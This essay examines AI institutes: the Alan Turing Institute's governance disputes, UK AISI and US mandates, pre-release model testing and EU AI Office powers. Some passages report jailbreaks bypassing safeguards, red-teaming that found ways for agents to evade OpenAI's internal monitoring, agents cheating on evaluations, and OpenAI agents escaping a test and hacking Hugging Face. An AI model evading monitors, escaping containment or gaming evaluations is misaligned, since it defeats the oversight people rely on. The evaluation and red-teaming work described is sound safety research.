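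*How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay Muffett (2025) reposted on his blog in May 2025, takes up the same charge and tries to explain how the institute missed the rise of language models. It draws on interviews with current and former staff, academics, research funders and civil servants, most of them unnamed. Its main explanation is that the founding universities were both "customers and suppliers", paying into the institute, helping to run it and receiving grants from it. In 2019 the five founders put in £5 million and received £9.8 million, while the newer partner universities put in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

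The essay overstates this by calling it a profit, since a university has to spend a research grant on research. The figures are better evidence that the founders had an advantage over everyone else. The essay also says the founders hold most of the board seats and a veto, although the institute had rewritten its constitution more than a year earlier.

The criticism about language models is harder to answer. According to the essay, nothing the institute published before early 2023 mentioned them. The institute's strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023), apparently refers to them once in 66 pages. Senior researchers at the institute replied that these models had taken the whole world by surprise. They did surprise the public, but British newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's task force, discussed language models that year in a report widely read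 in the field.

Adrian Smith, the chief executive at the time, defended the institute's record by pointing to its briefings for officials, training sessions and roundtables. These are useful, but none involves testing a new model. The essay also claims that the government set up AISI because it was dissatisfied with the universities' advice, but cites no document to support this. Dissatisfaction was plausibly one motive among several, since a government content with its advisers would have had less reason to hire new ones.

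EPSRC's panel was more positive about the research, finding "strong evidence" of high-quality work. It also confirmed that the institute had helped the UK's international standing in AI. Foreign and industrial partners described the institute as a convenient single point of entry to British universities, and a dozen government departments used its 2019 guidance on AI ethics. The critics and the panel were partly answering different questions, since an institute can do all this well and still miss the most important development in its field.

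### Defence and security research

The institute was doing security work well before ministers demanded more of it, though it is commonly seen as an academic talking shop. In 2019 the institute and its government partners launched a research centre for defence and security with an initial £3.5 million. The centre was to concentrate on "useable outputs" such as software, according to the University of Southampton's *The Alan Turing Institute launches new defence and national security applied research* (2019). The partners came to include the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ and the security service MI5. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that the institute's income from government contracts rose from £2.9 million in the year to March 2021 to £12.9 million in the year to March 2025.

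One tool under development, Smoke and Mirrors, convincingly imitates the control system of a power grid or water plant. Malware that enters the imitation system behaves as if it had reached its target, so defenders can see what it is designed to do. The institute is also building benchmarks for AI systems that defend infrastructure. Its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, founded in 2022, publishes policy research on subjects such as disinformation.

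Even *How not to build an AI Institute* praises this programme and suggests keeping the Centre, perhaps as a sister organisation to AISI. The essay credits the programme's success to its own team and research agenda, close ties to the intelligence agencies and a clear sense of mission. It also calls the programme the least academic part of the institute. If so, its success is stronger evidence for having full-time staff and a demanding customer than for the academic model.

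The programme weakens the argument that only a body inside government can work with secret agencies, but it doesn't show that the Turing could have done AISI's job. Finding out what an unreleased model can do requires different skills from using AI to protect a power station, and a different relationship with the companies that build such models.

### The dispute over its purpose

EPSRC's panel recommended further funding on condition that the institute reform its governance, clarify its strategy, produce a plan for carrying it out and set out its finances for five years. In May 2024 EPSRC awarded it £100 million of core funding over five years, which allowed it to plan ahead for the first time in several years. The annual amount was to rise from £18 million in the first year to £22 million in the fifth.

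It also had to shrink its portfolio. Under the new strategy it would focus on defence and national security, the environment, and health. Managers reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them. Jean Innes, who succeeded Smith as chief executive, said the choices did not reflect the quality of the work. More than 90 staff complained to the board in 2024 about the cost-cutting, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. The institute later told roughly 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

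In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute asking for something narrower still, a coherent programme that would serve the government's "defence, national security and sovereign ambitions", Computer Weekly reported. "Sovereign" here means technology that the UK controls itself. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* adds that Kyle also expected the reforms to reduce the charity's dependence on government money from 2026-27. To press for these changes, he threatened to withdraw the £100 million.

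In August, whistleblowers took their complaints to the Charity Commission, accusing the leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a "toxic internal culture" and failing in the institute's mission. Doug Gurr, the chair, said there was "no substance" to the accusations, in the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. An independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns. But the science minister Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body of which EPSRC is part, had passed that complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team instead of looking into it itself. The earlier finding deserves some weight, but it could not settle the complaints made to the Commission.

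Innes announced her resignation within weeks, and Kyle moved to another post in September's reshuffle. Chalmers (2025), writing in UnHerd, saw the affair as a metaphor for British state capacity, because a publicly funded body had ignored a minister's pleas. That was unfair to the institute, because it promised to step up its defence work. In October 2025 it announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported that the institute also kept its work on the environment and health.

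The compromise did not satisfy UKRI, the institute's funder. In April 2026, its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's scientific excellence but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to adopt a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, bring back external scientific advice, and agree a way of measuring value for money. UKRI gave it until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would examine. Gurr had just left to chair the Competition and Markets Authority.

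George Williamson, the incoming chief executive, had run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. In October 2026 he said that the institute's main focus would be national resilience, including protecting critical systems and spotting state-backed disinformation. He argued that the UK should not depend solely on foreign AI that others could restrict or switch off, and that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Williamson had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some in the industry assign to AI wiping out humanity.

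By 30 November the official verdict had improved. A midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The timing fits the independent assessment that UKRI had promised. The improvement probably reflects better plans and controls more than research results, because seven months is too short for a new research programme to have produced many.

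In 2023 EPSRC's panel said a national institute should be independent and impartial and bring together experts from across the country, but in 2026 UKRI's reviewers wanted the Turing to serve one national mission. An institute whose funder sets its subject can still be independent in its methods and findings, but it gives up part of what distinguishes an academic institute from a government one. The Turing has moved closer to AISI in this respect, though the two still study different things.

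### Which faults come from the academic form

Several of the Turing's problems were specific to the institute. The trustees' vetoes came from one agreement, and new rules could remove them without changing how academics work. UKRI's auditors found that staff had filled in timesheets inconsistently, so the institute could not show that the pay it charged to some public grants matched the hours people had worked. Better bookkeeping could fix that too. Choosing five universities as founders left others feeling shut out. *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a slide deck by a University of Cambridge computer scientist, calls the original set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented.

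Governments are partly to blame. EPSRC's year-by-year funding discouraged long projects, and ministers kept changing what they wanted from the institute. It began with data science, then took on AI and a data ethics group, and now has a mission in national resilience. The Cambridge slides also describe "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence". A clearer purpose from the start might have prevented much of the dispute.

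Like the Turing, the Vector Institute in Toronto is an independent non-profit organisation set up with public and corporate money, and many of its researchers hold university posts. But Vector, founded in 2017, specialised in machine learning from the beginning, with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as its chief scientific adviser. *How not to build an AI Institute* contrasts it favourably with the Turing for building an open-source tool that detects and corrects biased training data. An institute can therefore rely on part-time academics and university partners without missing the main developments in AI. The Turing's weakness in language models had more to do with whom it recruited and what they thought important.

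Even in a well-run academic institute, researchers choose their own questions. A minister can pay for a particular study, as the six-week project showed, but has to negotiate for each new one. The researchers' independence is an advantage for most research, because ministers are poor judges of which ideas will matter in ten years. It becomes a problem when officials need the same tests repeated on every new model.

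Canada already had Vector and Mila when it created a government AI safety institute, so it can hardly have been short of academic expertise in deep learning. Weak academic institutes therefore cannot be the whole reason a government creates a safety institute. Canada may have acted partly to keep up with its allies.

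## Which risks the mandate covers

Unlike an academic institute, a government AI safety institute has a list of subjects that ministers approve and can change without passing a law. The British and American governments both changed their lists in 2025 and removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

### The British list of 2023

When the UK government founded AISI, it chose four areas for the institute's early evaluations:

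- abilities that help people do harm, including cyber-crime, disinformation, weapons acquisition and work with dangerous biology or chemistry
- effects on society, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy
- the strength of safeguards, such as whether a determined user can get round them or a thief can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
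- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain a system that deceives its operators, copies itself or works around attempts to stop it

These areas need different tests. A chemistry test looks for individual answers that are dangerous because they are correct. A test for loss of control gives a model a task and tools, and checks whether it deceives the people in charge. A test for bias has to compare many answers, because each may look harmless on its own.

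Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to shortlist job applicants, and it picks 30% of CVs with one set of names but only 27% of identical CVs with another. Nobody could detect this gap from a single decision, but a tester who submitted about 3,500 CVs of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. If 100,000 people with the disfavoured names applied, about 3,000 fewer of them would be shortlisted than if they had names from the other set.

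The government expected AISI to do some of its work on societal impacts after models were released, using incident reports and usage data. It also wanted AISI to build on existing work by others, including the Alan Turing Institute.

The list, though broad, applied only to the most advanced AI, so a bank's ten-year-old credit-scoring program was outside AISI's remit even if its decisions were unfair. None of the four areas included employment, although Michelle Donelan wrote in her foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology. The government said the list would probably expand as the institute grew.

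### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute grew, but in February 2025 the government cut part of its 2023 list of risks. In the parliamentary statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said that AISI's team focused on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and two risks the 2023 list had not named, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would now have a team working on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

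Kyle also said that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He said the new name better described what the team had always done, which is only partly right. AISI's founders had included both safety and security in its scope, and misuse came first on their list of risks. But the list also included biased answers and discrimination, so Kyle did narrow the scope.

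Freedom of speech had never been one of the four areas. The closest was disinformation, and some people see work on it as a pretext for censorship. Kyle may have wanted to reassure the new American administration. According to The National (2026), its party had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, which it accused of imposing "radical left-wing ideas".

Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways of reducing discrimination. As he described them, neither involved testing each new frontier model for bias before release. AISI was the part of government that had access to those models, so perhaps no part of government was left to do this testing.

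Loss of control stayed in the mandate. Kyle, citing Yoshua Bengio's international report, said that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI's research since then is consistent with his statement. Its work on self-copying and human control has continued, and its 2026 tests for cheating concern the same problem.

Some research on society also continued, such as the persuasion study in *Science*, which came out after the change of name. AISI can defend this research on security grounds because the 2023 list included persuasion both as a tool for malicious actors and as an effect on society. Research on a chatbot that ranks CVs unfairly would be harder to defend that way. Social research seems to have survived best where a criminal or a hostile state could exploit the ability being studied.

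### Three names for the American center

The American institute began with a mandate about as broad as AISI's. In May 2024 it covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) from ANSI, the private organisation that coordinates American standards.

The testing was narrower from the start. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, a set of slides from June 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, planned an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. She also argued that safety would make people trust AI, trust would lead them to adopt it, and adoption would speed up innovation. Innovation was already a goal before the Trump administration, though Kelly saw safety as the way to achieve it.

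In late May 2025 the new administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science".

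The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Individual rights were no longer on the list. The word "demonstrable" presumably excludes dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a permanent loss of human control. But lack of evidence can't be the reason for leaving out bias, which Gender Shades and NIST's own tests of facial recognition had already demonstrated.

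Lutnick also gave the center tasks that AISI does not have. NIST says the center is to compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The mandate therefore explicitly covers a Chinese model that secretly works against its user, but not an American one. Kyle wanted AISI to test models wherever they came from.

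The staff's research is somewhat broader than their list of tasks. They have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST has announced the center's guidance on preparing for incidents during model training or testing.

CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name by 12 October. The order probably prompted the change, but replacing the term alone would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so putting innovation before standards was a separate decision.

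The change of term from AI to "super intelligence" (SI) had almost no effect on scope. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that SI in the order includes everything that federal law already called AI. This covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films.

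The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

The center's tasks are essentially those of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI", although the list published at the time by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, differs slightly on which parts of NIST the center works with. Because the tasks have barely changed, the new name could mislead people. As Giella notes, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical system that goes beyond human abilities. Fears about losing control are strongest for such systems, but loss of control is still not on the center's list.

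Much of the center's recent output concerns foreign competition and misuse. In 2026 it assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has asked for public comments by February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies acquire it. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the center for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

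In the same month, the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the law also specified the center's tasks, a commerce secretary could no longer change them by announcing new ones.

### The mandates by subject

The table below lists the subjects the two governments have asked their institutes to cover and those the Turing has worked on.

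| Subject | AISI in 2023 | AISI since 2025 | US center in late 2026 | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes, with more on crime | Yes, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Partly, through cyber-defence and research on disinformation |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not listed, though staff study cheating by AI agents | Open to researchers, but not a stated priority |
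| Bias and rights | Yes, for advanced AI | Not a focus | Not listed | Yes, including ethics guidance for government |
| Economic effects | Not an evaluation priority | Not listed | International competition only | Open to researchers, but not a stated priority |
| Uses of AI for public benefit | Only indirectly, by making AI safer to adopt | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes, including weather forecasting and health |
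| Skills | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, including training for PhD students |

The Turing covers the most subjects in the table, but its researchers are free to drop most of them, whereas a government institute is supposed to keep testing for the risks on its list. The Turing's shift towards national resilience also makes it less likely to take up the subjects that AISI has dropped.

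### Arguments for a narrow mandate

Araujo and colleagues argued for focus in 2024, and their argument still applies. If AISI spread its experts across weapons, fraud, hiring, privacy, education and employment, each team might be too small to keep up with new models. A focused institute can also become good enough at one subject for developers to want its advice.

A narrow mandate also makes it clearer who will use the institute's findings. If AISI finds that a model can exploit flaws in hospital software, the National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals, but if it finds that a model shortlists 30% of one group of job applicants and 27% of another, someone has to work out whether this is unlawful and whether the developer or the employer is responsible. Security officials are more likely to know what they want. When Scale AI asked the American center which area of national security to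 start with, the government chose chemistry, Scale's head of policy told FedScoop.

But the government can have a public body use research on bias if it wants to. The UK already has equality and data protection regulators that could use the results.

Security partners are another reason to stay narrow. Kyle's statement named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Such bodies may share more with an institute that concentrates on their problems and handles secrets as they do. But an institute that studies crime jointly with the Home Office is badly placed to judge whether the police use facial recognition fairly. Someone should study AI's effects on rights, but perhaps a body other than AISI.

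Narrow mandates may also survive elections better. The American institute barely avoided major budget cuts in early 2025, according to Axios, and continued under a new name with a shorter list of risks. Few politicians object to testing for chemical weapons, but they disagree about what counts as bias. The CVs in the example above were identical, so the gap was clearly unfair, but real groups of applicants may differ in experience. When they do, a tool usually can't both treat equally experienced people alike and shortlist the same share of each group.

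This supports Kyle's reluctance to have AISI decide what counts as bias, but it is a weaker reason for AISI not to measure bias. AISI could report both the difference in shares and the treatment of equally experienced applicants, and leave the judgement to a regulator or a court. It already tests models for dangerous abilities without deciding whether a developer may release them.

### Rights and present harms

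Supporters of a broad mandate point to harms that are already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out many of them. The committee, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, held ten sessions with witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions. It credited the government with important steps against some risks, especially in national security, but concluded that the law on AI and human rights was "patchy and confused".

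The committee was most concerned about equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy when AI harms them. It heard about four uses of AI in particular:

- making sexualised deepfake images of women and girls
- profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people
- flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause
- scanning people's faces in public without their consent

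AISI's criminal misuse team might deal with some of the deepfakes, especially those of children. The other three uses are largely outside AISI's mandate. Returning to the 2023 list would not cover all of them, because a tool that profiles prisoners need not involve a frontier model. The harm also depends on what the prison does with the profile. Testing a general-purpose model before release cannot show whether a manager will later discipline someone on the model's advice without checking it.

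Most of these examples are therefore better evidence for regulating the use of AI than for widening AISI's mandate. The committee mainly recommends regulation, in the form of a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

The committee's complaint about developers is a better argument for widening AISI's mandate. It found that large AI companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. A local council that buys a chatbot cannot see how the developer trained it. If thousands of products use the same frontier model, one good test for bias before release could save every buyer from running its own. AISI already examines many of these models, and once someone has designed the test, submitting a few thousand CVs to a model takes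 little work.

Defenders of the narrow mandate can reply that academics and regulators can test for bias after release, as Gender Shades did. Delay also matters less for bias than for weapons, because a developer can correct an unfair model but nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent once they have spread.

This reply depends on someone noticing the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. An applicant whom a chatbot leaves off a shortlist will probably never find out, and so cannot complain to a regulator. The committee also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and it listed regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections.

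A narrow mandate does little harm if another public body has the staff and access to test for what the institute leaves out. The UK could create such a body by setting up the regulator the committee wants and giving it its own technical staff. Until then, AISI could run a small set of bias tests on the models it already examines and pass the results to existing regulators, while keeping its focus on security.

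## Access to unreleased models and the legal powers behind it

AISI can test frontier models before release only because their developers allow it. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to give the government early access. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had reached such an agreement with these companies. Sunak announced it a few weeks later as a promise of "early or priority access", but nobody had yet worked out what that meant in practice.

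### How a test before release works

The two sides first have to agree on what the tester will receive. The British government initially asked for the models' weights, which would have let its staff examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The companies refused. The weights are their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials then realised that a chat interface would be enough for their planned tests and dropped the request. TIME reports that they came to put good relations with the companies first, because antagonising them could mean losing access altogether.

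Without the weights, the testers had to use the developers' computers, where employees might watch. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass the test without making it safer. As a compromise, the developers agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models.

AISI therefore uses harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, gave the example of asking a model for help with a harmless virus, because a model that can design advanced experiments for a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This works for general skills, but less well if the developer has removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, since the substitute would then overstate the risk. AISI's staff keep their secret knowledge out of the model, but use it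 to choose a good substitute and judge the answers.

An agreement can provide several kinds of access:

- **The ordinary interface**, which customers will later use, shows how the finished product behaves.
- **A version with reduced safeguards** answers requests that the product would refuse. Testers need it because a refusal hides what the model knows, and a criminal may later find a way round the refusal.
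- **Internal documents**, such as the developer's own test results, show what the company has already tried. They can also help testers find out whether the model saw their questions during training.

Testers usually have days or weeks to test a model before release, because every week of delay costs the developer sales and may let a rival launch first. The American voluntary scheme of 2026 allows the government up to 30 days. A short window favours automated tests over studies with human volunteers. It also makes testers more likely to underestimate a model's abilities, because it takes time to find the instructions and tools that bring them out fully.

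Within that window, testers typically combine question sets, longer tasks in which the model acts on a simulated computer system, and attempts to break the safeguards. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude, they found that people could "routinely" get round its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The model also outperformed every other model they had tested on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research.

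The testers then report to the developer and brief officials, but TIME found that AISI often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a test changes a release.

If AISI thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and the developer disagrees, nobody in the British government can forbid the launch. AISI can argue its case, warn ministers and help other agencies prepare, and a minister can phone the developer's chief executive.

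### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. AISI had access to the model. Westminster Brief reported that a minister told Parliament the institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos.

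AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of its tests were short exercises in which the model had to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

A longer test simulated an attack on a company network. The attack took 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

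With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). But an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover, and even at 7% the chance would be about 30%.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The comparison with earlier models is more reliable, since they attacked the same network.

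### What academics can usually get

A university could have built a similar network, but it could have tested Mythos on it that April only with Anthropic's permission. Most academics study closed models after launch, through the same interface as paying customers and with all the safeguards in place. The terms of service may also forbid the attacks a safety researcher wants to try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers hold back because they fear losing their accounts or legal action, and that companies' own researcher access programmes do not solve the problem.

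Some academics see models early because developers hire outside experts to look for faults before a launch. These experts work under contract and usually have to keep what they see confidential. Their work gives their universities no right to test the next model.

A PhD student can, however, download an open-weight model, examine its internal workings, retrain it or remove its safeguards. AISI can do none of this with a closed model that it reaches through an interface. In hacking, the best open-weight models of 2026 were four to seven months behind the closed ones, so academics can study slightly older models more thoroughly than AISI studies the newest. That delay hardly matters for research on how such models reason, but it is too long for anyone who has to warn hospitals before a new model launches.

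### Whether only a state can get deep access

In the autumn of 2026, METR, the non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, examined confidential data at Anthropic and internal safety systems at OpenAI. This disproved one argument for government institutes, that developers will show their most sensitive material only to a state.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

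METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

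Readers cannot investigate this very far, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same.

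METR had kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing but has to trust METR's reading of it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of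 progress and what it expected of future models, not to anything it had observed in current ones. METR's opinion may have had some influence, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

The work at OpenAI was shorter and more like a penetration test. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and also that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

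So non-state bodies can also get deep access, though METR's depended on an invitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since developers do not choose AISI from among competing contractors, but they can refuse it access just as they can METR. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that political opponents have also attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk.

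A discovery in cryptography is better evidence that states get information others do not. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms in public and withheld their methods.

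This was sensible, because a government can protect its own networks and coordinate the replacement of weak cryptography, and METR cannot. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that after the Americans briefed it, the British cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

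However, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to disclose, which is different from letting a government inspect the company. They also went to their home government first. The UK has a respected institute and agreements with both companies, but its cybersecurity agency was still briefed by the US government.

### Voluntary access under American pressure

The US center has no power of its own to demand a model, but the administration can put great pressure on American companies. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A company that waits for approval is hardly participating voluntarily in the usual sense.

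The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore had trouble finding out what it involved.

The same pressure led to the request that interrupted AISI's access that month. The White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, making it available only to a set of American organisations, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By Kelly's count, the company had twice within a month not submitted a model to AISI.

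The interruption lasted only 17 days, but that can be long enough to miss a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly reports that the White House's request covered these models.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU has given its AI Office legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Formally, some of these powers belong to the European Commission, of which the Office is part. They come from four articles of the AI Act:

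- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer.
- **Article 92** lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.
- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
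- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can incur one by refusing access for an evaluation.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After only four months of enforcement, it is too early to judge how well the powers work.

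"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Office may hear about a model while it is still in training.

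But the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the power to evaluate is most useful after release. It may not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. AISI's voluntary agreements can give it access to a model earlier than EU law can, as long as developers honour them.

| Tester | Unreleased models | Internal company data | Can the developer refuse? | Power over release |
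|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Seldom | Seldom | Yes | None |
| METR | By invitation | By invitation | Yes | None |
| AISI | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | None |
| US center | By agreement | By agreement | Yes, in law | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Limited | Can demand it | Only at the risk of a fine | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### The gaps in British law

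British MPs began pressing for something firmer than voluntary commitments after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether they were still sufficient.

Another group of MPs concluded that they were not. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, from undefined thresholds for acceptable risk to weak protection for whistleblowers. Three of the gaps directly concern AISI's work.

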